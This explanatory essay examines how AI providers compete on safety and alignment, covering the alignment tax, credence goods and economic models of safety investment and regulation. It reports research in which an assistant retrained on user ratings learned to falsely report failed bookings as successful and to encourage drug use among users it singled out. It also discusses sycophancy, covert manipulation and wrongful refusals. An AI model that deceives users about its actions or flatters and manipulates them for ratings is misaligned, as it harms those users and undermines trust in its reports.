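# Safety and Alignment as a Dimension of Competition Among AI Providers

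## What counts as safety when AI providers compete

An AI provider is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to users or other businesses. The best-known products are chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, each of which already had hundreds of millions of users in 2024, according to *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), an economic study of this market. Providers compete on price and above all on performance, meaning whatever quality leads users to choose a model, usually accuracy or helpfulness. They also differ in safety. For example, one assistant may refuse a request that another fulfills, or praise a business plan that another criticizes. Whether such differences gain or lose customers depends a good deal on what "safety" means.

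People who train models tend to speak of alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They granted that these criteria can conflict, as when a user, who is also the person choosing the product, wants help with something that would harm somebody else.

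### Who bears the harm, and who can see it

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, such as the exhaust that pedestrians breathe from an old diesel car. When a company uses a language model to write social media posts, it gets the clicks, but the public is exposed to any false claims in the posts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, point out that companies may answer for such harms only when a court finds them liable.

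A credence attribute is a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. The idea extends an older classification of goods by when buyers learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a good that shoppers inspect before buying, and wine as one that they judge when they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, with repair services as the typical case. A car owner whose mechanic replaces the engine can tell that the car runs again, but not whether an adjustment would have been enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a survey estimating that more than half of auto repairs are unnecessary. An AI model's encouraging assessment of a business plan is similarly hard to judge.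 If the business fails, there are many possible causes, so the founder never finds out whether she needed a franker answer.

Four different things go by the name of safety in this market, and they come out differently on both counts.

| Sense of safety | Who bears the harm | When a buyer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Mostly third parties, sometimes the user | After use for one's own requests, never for other people's |
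| Reliability | The user, and those who rely on the user's work | Before use in a trial, otherwise after use |
| Avoiding catastrophic harm to third parties | The public | Never, from ordinary use |
| Not manipulating the user | The user | Usually never |

Customers notice refusals mostly when a model declines an innocent question because it resembles a dangerous one. *SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The original model wrongly refused 4.67 percent of them, while models trained with two existing safety methods refused 35 percent and about 65 percent. The rates would be lower for everyday questions, since the test prompts were designed to look suspicious. Still, customers see these wrongful refusals and don't see the harmful answers that the same training withheld from other people.

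Reliability means that the model does the task correctly and gives a true account of what it did. OpenAI reported progress on this with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should contain only material from the supplied text. A business can run the same kind of check on its own documents before it signs a contract, and a programmer sees at once when the model's code fails. But a patient who gets bad advice about a symptom may never find out that it was bad, so reliability is closer to a credence attribute when the user lacks the expertise to check.

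Catastrophic harm is rare but very large damage, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks during a task. Refusals are one safeguard against it, but users can't see others in a conversation, such as monitoring and protecting the model from theft. Most of the victims would not be customers of the provider. An ordinary user could chat with a model for years without learning how likely it was to contribute to a disaster.

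Manipulation is different because the person it harms is the customer, who usually cannot see it. Being hard to see is nearly part of what manipulation means. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, and defines it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. The paper adds that asking users whether they were manipulated does not settle the matter, since they may misunderstand how the system works and the question itself may lead them to say yes.

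Reliability is the only one of the four whose failures both harm the buyer and are mostly visible to him, so ordinary competition should supply it best. Providers need another reason to supply the other three. Jagadeesan and colleagues model one such reason as a safety constraint, the highest level of safety violation a firm can show before it suffers reputational or legal damage. They assume a stricter constraint for large established firms, which can make entry easier for newcomers. Credence markets can also discipline sellers by themselves, but only under demanding conditions. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers must be alike, they must buy diagnosis and treatment together, and either they can verify the service or the law makes the seller liable for inadequate service. A chat assistant provides diagnosis and treatment together, but its users differ widely and few of them can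 verify the advice they get.

### The alignment tax

Safety training and similar measures can also reduce a model's performance, a side effect called the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues looked for it after giving their models a long prompt of example conversations to elicit better behavior. Small models got worse at other tasks, while large ones did about as well as before. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They removed much of the loss by mixing in training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from.

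Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, brought the problem back. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on 1,000 examples of refusals. Before this training, it averaged 63.40 percent on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.40 percent of harmful questions. Training on examples with long reasoning before the refusal lowered accuracy to 56.31 percent and harmful answers to 30.80 percent. Training on examples with almost immediate refusals lowered harmful answers to 0.80 percent, but accuracy fell to 32.49 percent, below that of the model from which the reasoning model had been built. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training is a separate last stage.

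That conclusion now looks too strong. Sun and colleagues define the tax as max(0, *J*<sub>before</sub> − *J*<sub>after</sub>), where *J* is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, and then train on safety and reasoning together. At each step, they compute one parameter update for safety and another for reasoning. Where the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. They claim that this effectively eliminates the tax, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. General ability rose from 73.35 to 73.84 on a mid-sized model but fell from 65.50 to 64.82 on a smaller one, and the largest model's score on a knowledge test fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The reasoning score also leaves out wrongful refusals. Even after extra training against these, the smaller model refused 22.33 percent of the harmless prompts, nearly five times the original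 rate, which customers would also experience as lost performance.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety makes a model less useful. For competition, the size of any loss in usefulness matters more than whether there is one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic text to a model's early training, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it reduces capability only slightly and is simple to add.

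### How models learn from their users

The alignment tax concerns what a provider gives up for safety. A second pressure comes from what it can gain by training on customers' reactions. Feedback retraining has three steps:

1. The provider deploys a model.
2. It collects users' ratings, conversations and return visits.
3. It retrains the model so that responses like the well-received ones become more common, and then deploys the new version.

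InstructGPT came close to continuous training on user feedback. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers and noted that comparison and retraining could be repeated continuously, but they paid contractors to rank the outputs. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free, and they also track satisfaction, which the provider wants to raise anyway.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained an assistant on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The assistant was a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In one setting, a flight-booking tool failed. Admitting the error drew poor ratings, and within a few rounds the assistant was claiming that bookings had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as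 drug use, and only 2 percent of them rewarded encouragement. The retrained model identified these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving the rest sound advice. The retrained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a buyer who ran such tests could miss the change. The researchers concede that their simulated ratings do not represent real users in every setting. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can select for such behavior, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

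Market share affects what a provider can learn this way. Jagadeesan and colleagues observe that large companies generate high volumes of data from user interactions. Suppose one user in a hundred rates a conversation each week. A provider with 100 million users would collect a million ratings, and a rival with one million users would collect 10,000. If 2 percent of raters reward flattery of their worst ideas, training could pick up the pattern from 20,000 examples a week at the first firm and 200 at the second. The mix of raters presumably shifts too. Users who found an assistant too blunt and left no longer rate it, so a firm with a warm product keeps collecting ratings that favor warmth.

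### Cultivating user influence

Cultivating user influence means shaping users' beliefs, habits or attachment so that they rate the product higher or return more often than they would for the quality of its help alone. A behavior counts only if it is in the product because of this gain, whether a designer added it for that purpose or retraining kept it because it raised ratings or return visits.

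Carroll and colleagues describe a tool that makes the first condition more precise: a diagram of causes leading from the model's output to its training reward. The model has an incentive to influence anything that lies on a path to the reward. For an assistant that learns from ratings, one path runs from the answer through a solved problem to a thumbs-up, and another runs through the user's opinion of himself. Usefulness raises ratings through the first path. Someone who uses a good translation tool every day has formed a habit, but he will drop it when the translations get worse. Persuasiveness is an ability. A model that talks a smoker into quitting changes both his beliefs and his habits, but it isn't cultivating influence unless the gain in ratings explains why it does so. Being well liked is only a result, and accuracy and good manners can produce it too.

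The definition covers more than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find that notions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. This definition requires neither covertness nor harm, and selection by training can stand in for intent. Leaving out harm makes the definition easier to apply, because establishing harm requires knowing how the person would have fared otherwise, and people change even without AI. Because the definition is broader, a provider that declines to cultivate influence gives up more than one that only declines to manipulate.

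A tutoring program might praise a pupil's effort after a wrong answer, and she might gain confidence and open the program more often. This is cultivation if the praise grew warmer with every update because warm sessions got better ratings, and especially if mistakes now go uncorrected. It is not cultivation if the developer chose the praise because pupils who hear it learn more, and would keep it even if usage fell. A transcript may not show which is the case, but the developer's records of why it chose one version over another might.

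A companion app that pleads with the user not to leave is mostly an easier case. When a user types good night, the app replies that it will be lonely. The plea solves no problem for the user and works only through attachment, so a developer who wrote it to lengthen sessions is cultivating influence, even though nothing is hidden and the user may enjoy being missed. The case is harder when nobody wrote the plea. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of emotional pressure, so a model may first produce a plea by imitation. That plea meets the definition only once the provider keeps the pleading version because it brings users back, or retraining on those return visits strengthens the pleading.

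The last case is a model that learned to flatter users through training, though nobody intended it. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy, and experiments have examined how much users like it. It counts under the definition if ratings or return visits selected for it. The provider need not have intended the flattery, even though "cultivating" may imply a purpose, because the effect on the user is the same either way and a provider that trains on ratings can check what they reward. Intent still matters for blame and for the remedy. A developer can quickly delete a scripted plea, but flattery that came from ratings is likely to return unless the provider changes what it trains on, which may lower the model's ratings.

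Whether a firm can stay competitive while prioritizing safety depends on whether it profits from investing in safety, whether users choose safety when they have the choice, and what happens to a firm that refrains from exerting influence while its rivals exert it.

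## When safety investment pays for the firm that makes it

The argument that markets supply safety without outside help has three premises:

1. Somebody who can reward or punish the firm bears the harm.
2. That person or business can observe how safe the product is.
3. The firm captures the gain from making the product safer.

If all three conditions hold, a firm that spends $1 to prevent $2 of harm gets its money back, because customers will pay up to $2 more for the safer product. If any condition fails, the firm can lose money on an investment that would have been worthwhile for society as a whole.

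### Bearing the harm

Safety investment can pay for a provider when the customers harmed by a failure can leave. Reliability easily meets this condition. A law office whose assistant invents a court case is harmed by the mistake and can cancel its subscription. Business customers also pass on pressure from people who never bought the model. If an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy, the passenger is harmed first, but she may complain, sue or book elsewhere, so the airline has a reason to demand a better model. Manipulation also meets the condition, since it harms the user, who is free to leave.

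Refusing harmful requests usually does not pay for the provider, because the people protected are often not its customers. The victim of a fraudulent letter written with an AI model has no subscription to cancel. He can put pressure on the provider only through courts, regulators or the press, and it may be unclear whom he should blame. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes unsettled questions about whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable. For catastrophic harm, even clear liability would be a weak incentive, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A firm worth $10 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster can lose at most 1 percent of the damage.

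### Observing safety

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to show that hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values his car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality below 1, which average 0.5. An average car is then worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price to 0.6 doesn't help, because the average quality falls to 0.3 and the buyer's valuation to 0.45. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less than the price to a buyer, so nobody sells a car.

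The market for AI assistants hasn't collapsed like this because buyers can judge much of what they get, but the argument still applies to the qualities they can't judge. Akerlof notes that when buyers go by the average of a whole market, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. If one provider trains its assistant to give franker advice and users can't tell, they may trust AI advice in general slightly more, which helps the provider's rivals as much as the provider.

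Akerlof also lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee works only if somebody can establish that the product failed. A provider could refund customers for code that doesn't run, but hardly for overly flattering advice. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand in the future, if they eventually notice the poor quality.

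Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is strong enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that buyers learn a product's quality by using it, and that buyers tell each other immediately and without effort. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses them all. Even so, a firm will cheat if its price only just covers its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. The price has to be high enough that the future profits from staying honest are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

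Suppose a provider's reputation brings in $1 million a year above its costs. At 5 percent interest, that income is worth $20 million today, so the provider would not secretly cut its testing to save $5 million once. If price competition reduced the extra income to $200,000 a year, the reputation would be worth only $4 million, and the cut would pay. Customers need rival firms to switch to, but rivals that push prices down to cost also remove the profit that deterred the firm from cutting its testing. Klein and Leffler add that a firm has more to lose if it has made investments that it can't recover by selling them. An AI provider's advertising is such an investment, but its data centers are less so because it could rent them out.

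Reputation should therefore work best for reliability, at least where failures show up quickly. Its effect weakens the longer failures take to discover. If a provider saves money each year by hiding a flaw and users take ten years to discover it, the provider collects ten years of savings before it loses a customer. If users never find out, no price premium is high enough to deter the provider from hiding the flaw. Users usually never find out about manipulation, so reputation gives them little protection against it.

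Reputation can even discourage appropriate refusals, because customers mainly notice the wrongful ones. For catastrophic harm, customers learn from experience only that no disaster has happened yet, which is equally true of a careless firm that has been lucky.

### Capturing the gain

If a provider refuses a harmful request and the user takes it to a competitor, the provider loses a customer and the harm happens anyway. Precautions against catastrophe also benefit competitors, since a disaster caused by one provider would probably bring distrust and new regulation on all of them. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem in markets where customers can't identify who made a product, so a firm that lowers its quality reduces the whole industry's future sales. A provider that doesn't manipulate its users gives up ratings and return visits, and users who can't see the difference won't pay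 more in return.

Reliability is again the easiest case, because a provider that sells directly to its users can charge more for a more reliable model. But many people use AI models through other companies' products, and the provider then has to negotiate with those companies for its share of the gain.

### A provider and its business customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes this negotiation. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, called downstream firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about canceled bookings. These accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy thus assumes that a paying customer bears the harm and can see it, and asks how much safety the market then supplies. The game has four steps:

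1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, *n*, and trains the model on it.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step backward. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

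*c* = *a* + *b*/(*n*<sub>eff</sub>)<sup>β</sup>.

Here *a* is the accident cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly more data reduces it. With β = 1, doubling the data halves the reducible cost. The effective amount of data, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, is *k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. This formula fits frequent, fairly small errors that decline smoothly as training data grows. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

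Extra safety data never makes the model less useful in this setup, so collecting more of it carries no alignment tax. Tsoy reasons that firms already aim for the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and that more data only brings the model closer to that balance. But the most profitable balance can include manipulation. If a travel agency earns more when its chatbot flatters customers, better training would bring the chatbot closer to the most profitable amount of flattery. The results therefore apply to failures that cost a firm money, and have little bearing on behavior that harms customers but pleases them.

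A downstream firm keeps adding data until another unit costs as much as it saves. The unit costs λ and saves β*bA*/(*n*<sub>eff</sub>)<sup>1+β</sup>, where *A* is the rate at which the firm's profit falls as its cost per sale rises. Setting the two equal gives the effective amount of data at which the firm stops:

*k*<sub>m</sub> = (β*bA*/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>.

The firm adds only what the provider hasn't already supplied, so it collects *k*<sub>m</sub> − *n*<sup>ρ</sup>, or nothing if *n*<sup>ρ</sup> exceeds *k*<sub>m</sub>.

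Tsoy compares this choice with two benchmarks. One is the level that would maximize industry profit, meaning the combined profit of the provider and all the firms. The other would maximize market welfare, which adds the benefit that consumers get from their purchases. Each benchmark uses the same formula with a different value of *A*. With *m* firms, a market of size *M*, and products whose similarity γ runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the values are:

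- for a firm's own choice, *A* = 2(2 + γ(*m* − 2))*Mq*\* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(*m* − 1))];
- for industry profit, *A*<sub>ind</sub> = 2*Mq*\* / (2 + γ(*m* − 1));
- for market welfare, *A*<sub>mw</sub> = (3 + γ(*m* − 1))*Mq*\* / (2 + γ(*m* − 1)).

*Mq*\* is the number of units that each firm sells, with *q*\* = (1 − *a* − *w*) / (2 + γ(*m* − 1)), and *w* is the cost of running the model for each unit. Illustrative values of β = 1, *b* = 0.01, λ = 1, *M* = 1,000,000 and *a* + *w* = 0.5 give the following amounts of effective safety data per firm:

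| Market | What each firm chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, γ = 0.5 | 46 | 40 | 53 |
| Five firms, γ = 0.9 | 37 | 18 | 32 |

In both markets, the firms invest more than would be best for the industry, because part of each firm's gain is profit taken from its competitors, which adds nothing to the industry's total. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, which lowers the prices its competitors can get. Competitors' losses equal 25 percent of a firm's gain in the two-firm market and 77 percent in the market with five firms selling nearly identical products.

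Yet each firm invests less in the more competitive market, 37 units compared with 46, mainly because it makes about 89,000 sales there instead of 200,000. Safety data can therefore save it money on fewer sales. A given saving per sale raises profit more in that market, but not enough to make up for the lost sales. Most of the decline in investment comes from the number of firms, since five firms whose products were no more similar than in the two-firm market would each invest about 38 units. Competition thus lowers investment in absolute terms, even though it raises investment relative to what the industry would prefer. The absolute level is what matters to chatbot users, and avoidable accident costs per sale are 25 percent higher with five firms.

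According to the table, the five firms also invest more than is best for market welfare. In Tsoy's model this happens when γ²(*m* − 1) + γ is greater than 2, which is impossible with only two firms. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds only in an appendix. Suppose this harm is as large as the firms' own avoidable accident costs, and enough training would eliminate it. The best level for the five firms then rises from 32 to 44, so their choice of 37 is too low. Harm a little over a third as large would be enough to make their choice too low. Tsoy also points out an effect in the other direction. Safer models lower the firms' costs, so they sell more, and consumers are exposed to more of whatever harm training can't remove.

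### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's data improves the model for every firm at once, so the return on that data grows with the number of firms it serves. If there are enough firms, the provider may invest so much that they add nothing themselves. But the provider has to recover its spending through access fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what each firm gains.

Suppose that the five firms pay by subscription and that the provider gets half of each firm's gain. Suppose also that the provider's data costs a tenth as much per unit as the firms' data, and that ρ is 0.5. Because the provider pays the whole cost of its data but gets only half the benefit, it collects about 156 units, when 625 would be best for the industry given how the firms respond. Fees charged per token, the unit of text that language models process, make the shortfall worse because they add to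 the cost of every sale. The firms then sell less, and the provider earns and invests less than it would from subscriptions.

This shortfall makes safety more expensive, because five firms separately collect data that the provider could have collected once. The chatbots are just as safe, since each firm adds data until it reaches 37 either way. They would be less safe only if a provider that received the full benefit would have gone beyond the firms' own target. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The firms would jointly be willing to pay for more investment, but each negotiates its own fee, and only after the provider has spent the money.

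OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete in a market very different from one with a single provider. In another appendix, Tsoy argues that competing providers would lower the fees and leave safety investment unchanged. That conclusion depends heavily on the extension's assumption that firms pair up with providers before anyone invests in safety. A provider therefore can't win customers by training a safer model, which is the kind of competition that matters most here. The extension also requires some obstacle to switching. Without one, the providers would undercut each other until none earned anything from its customers, and they would leave the market. This is close to Klein and Leffler's finding that quality requires a price above cost. The model also has no deadlines, so it can't capture the pressure to release a product before a competitor does.

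### What regulation changes

Tsoy finds that several kinds of regulation raise safety investment, though each has a drawback. A minimum standard for the finished chatbots has no effect if firms already exceed it. In the five-firm market, a standard of 30 would change nothing, while a standard of 44 would make every firm collect more. That would lower industry profit but be worthwhile if consumers suffered as much harm as in the earlier example. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the model.

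Audits that require the provider to collect a certain amount of safety data work differently, because the firms respond by collecting less themselves. If a regulator required 625 units instead of the 156 that the provider would choose, the chatbots would be no safer, but the industry would spend less on safety. Users would get a safer product only if the requirement exceeded about 1,360 units, and a requirement that high might drive the provider out of the market.

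Fines for accidents increase *b*. With β = 1, quadrupling *b* doubles the firms' target but lowers their profits. Tsoy shows that shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves investment unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. The total amount they have to pay would then matter more than the disputed question of whether developers or buyers should be accountable. The result assumes that the provider and each firm can bargain over the firm's safety investment as well as the fee, and that the regulator detects violations perfectly.

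Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but somebody has to fund them. Subsidizing the firms makes the final product safer where they add their own data. Subsidizing the provider makes it safer only where the firms add none, and otherwise just saves the firms money. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the provider and the firms could fund part of the subsidies, since they jointly gain from investment that none of them will pay for alone.

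Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) are less optimistic about minimum standards in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their simplest model, a provider raises a product's safety and a specialist company then raises it further. The two companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. With an even split and all other parameters set to 1, the provider raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

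Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product reaches without a rule. The provider can now invest nothing, knowing that the specialist will do all the work to reach 0.49 rather than give up the business. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49. If the required level were only 0.38, safety would fall further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak standard backfires in this way.

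Safety standards for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the provider must raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this just by promising to meet those levels, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

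Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably explains much of it. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the provider's share is fixed before it invests, so it loses almost nothing by leaving the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's game, the fee is set after the provider invests, and a provider that has done less cannot charge as much. Tsoy's order seems more realistic when a provider sets its prices once a model exists. Laufer and colleagues' order would fit better under a long-term agreement to share revenue from future models, and a weak standard aimed only at the specialist would then be riskier.

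In both models, a downstream company can't make the product less safe than it was when the company received it. However, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reports that further training can undo an AI model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact, sometimes without the downstream developer intending it. This further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. An audit of the provider's model therefore can't guarantee that the product built on it is safe.

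### Ratings as information for buyers

If buyers can't observe safety themselves, a third party might assess it for them. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used evidence up to June 3 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies.

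Anthropic ranked first on the Future of Life Institute's AI safety scorecard with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got failing grades. Grades can change quickly. xAI had a D and ranked fourth in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

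These grades give outsiders information they could not get by using the products. An ordinary customer cannot tell whether a company has a serious plan for halting a dangerous model, and is unlikely to read its safety documents. The grades also reach people who buy software for businesses. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the trade publication eWeek presented the results as raising questions about vendor governance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the results to a general audience and emphasized companies that had weakened their commitments.

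But the index mostly grades how companies act, not how their models behave in a particular job. A travel agency that wants to know how often a chatbot will misstate a cancellation policy learns more by testing it on a few hundred old customer questions. The overall grade also combines areas that matter to different people. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), the highest grade any company got in that area. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, and the institute warns that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

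Customers would have little reason to pay more for protection against catastrophe even if safety grades were perfectly accurate, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Some might pay more on principle, and a large business might worry about being associated with a disaster. Regulators and investors may have more use for such grades than customers.

Ratings could do more about manipulation, because the customer bears the harm and mainly lacks information. None of the index's six areas is devoted to manipulation. A useful rating would also be harder to produce than one based on company documents. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery can miss manipulation, so evaluators would have to test how an assistant behaves with different kinds of users over long periods, and repeat the tests whenever the provider updated the model.

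## How safety requirements affect new firms entering the market

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have worried that a few companies will dominate the market for AI models. An established company, or incumbent, has more users and more money, so it can collect more data and train better models, which attract still more users. A newcomer, or entrant, might never catch up.

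*Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) suggests that safety requirements may make it easier for new firms to compete when those firms face less scrutiny than incumbents. An incumbent has to use part of its training data to make its model safer, which somewhat reduces the model's performance. An entrant under less scrutiny can use nearly all of its data to improve performance, so it may match the incumbent with far less data. The 2025 version keeps the theorems from the version first circulated in September 2024 but words some of the conclusions more cautiously.

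### Two companies and two targets

The study replaces language models with linear formulas, which are simple enough to analyze with algebra. Each question is a list of numbers, *x*, and each answer is a single number. The formula β<sub>1</sub> produces the answer users like best, and β<sub>2</sub> produces the safest answer.

Suppose people ask about mixing cleaning products, and the number is how much detail the answer contains, from 0 to 10. Users might like 10 best, while the safest answer is 6. A model that answers 8 is 2 away from both, so its squared error is 4 on each count. For a whole model, the performance loss and the safety violation are averages over all questions:

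*L*<sub>1</sub>(β) = average of (β<sub>1</sub>·*x* − β·*x*)²

*L*<sub>2</sub>(β) = average of (β<sub>2</sub>·*x* − β·*x*)²

Here β is the company's own formula and β·*x* is its answer. Competition then works like this:

1. Each company starts with *N* questions that have no answers attached.
2. It labels a share α of them with the answers users like best, and the rest with the safest answers.
3. It fits β to these labels by ridge regression, a standard method that looks for the closest fit but adds a penalty, λ, on large coefficients. The penalty keeps the formula from following individual examples too closely.
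4. All users choose the company with the lower performance loss, as long as its safety violation is acceptable.

A company chooses α and λ to minimize its performance loss while keeping its safety violation at or below its safety constraint, τ. The incumbent's constraint, τ<sub>I</sub>, is lower than the entrant's, τ<sub>E</sub>, so the incumbent has to be safer.

Jagadeesan and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. Regulations often apply only to companies that train with a lot of computing power, and the public is more likely to catch a large company's mistakes. Suppose two providers' models are equally dangerous, each producing an outrageous response once in 10 million conversations. A provider with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such incidents daily, while one with 100,000 would average one every hundred days and look much safer.

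The market-entry threshold is the least data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance without exceeding its own safety constraint. It is written *N*<sub>E</sub>\*(*N*<sub>I</sub>, τ<sub>I</sub>, τ<sub>E</sub>, *D*<sub>W</sub>, *D*<sub>F</sub>), where *N*<sub>I</sub> is the size of the incumbent's dataset, *D*<sub>F</sub> is the mix of questions users ask, and *D*<sub>W</sub> is the distribution from which the two targets β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> come. *D*<sub>W</sub> determines the correlation ρ between the targets. At ρ = 0 they are unrelated, and as ρ approaches 1 the answers users like best are also the safest.

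### Entering against a company with unlimited data

The simplest case is also the most surprising one. The incumbent has infinitely many examples and the entrant has no safety constraint at all. Let *L*\* be the average squared distance between the answers users like best and the safest answers, which is 16 in the cleaning example. The threshold follows in a few steps, which Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in an appendix:

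1. With unlimited data, the incumbent needs no penalty, and its formula becomes a weighted average of the two targets, αβ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − α)β<sub>2</sub>.
2. Its performance loss is therefore (1 − α)²*L*\* and its safety violation is α²*L*\*.
3. It wants α as large as possible but must keep α²*L*\* at or below τ<sub>I</sub>, so it chooses α = √(τ<sub>I</sub>/*L*\*).
4. Putting this α into the performance loss gives (√*L*\* − √τ<sub>I</sub>)². More data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the labels themselves.
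5. The entrant labels everything for performance. Its loss shrinks toward zero in proportion to *N*<sup>−ν</sup>, where ν measures how efficiently it learns from data.
6. The entrant catches up when *N*<sup>−ν</sup> equals the incumbent's remaining loss, which happens at

*N*<sub>E</sub>\* = (√*L*\* − √τ<sub>I</sub>)<sup>−2/ν</sup>.

This is finite whenever τ<sub>I</sub> is below *L*\*. If τ<sub>I</sub> is *L*\* or more, the incumbent can ignore safety too, and no finite amount of data is enough for the entrant. The theorem also requires that τ<sub>I</sub> be at least a quarter of *L*\*, so that the incumbent can label at least half of its data for performance.

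The result holds only up to constant factors, so its absolute numbers mean little, but it does show how strongly the threshold responds to the constraint. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from research on language models, which means that doubling the data reduces the loss by about 21 percent. With *L*\* = 1 and the constants ignored, the results are:

| Incumbent's constraint, τ<sub>I</sub> | Share it labels for performance | Loss it can't remove | Data the entrant needs | Entrant's safety violation compared with the incumbent's |
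|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | about 60 | 4 times as large |
| 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 | about 1,200 | 2 times as large |
| 0.81 | 90% | 0.01 | about 760,000 | 1.2 times as large |

Loosening the incumbent's constraint from 0.25 to 0.81 multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly 13,000. The figures also depend heavily on ν. If ν were 0.28, the entrant in the bottom row would need about 14 million examples.

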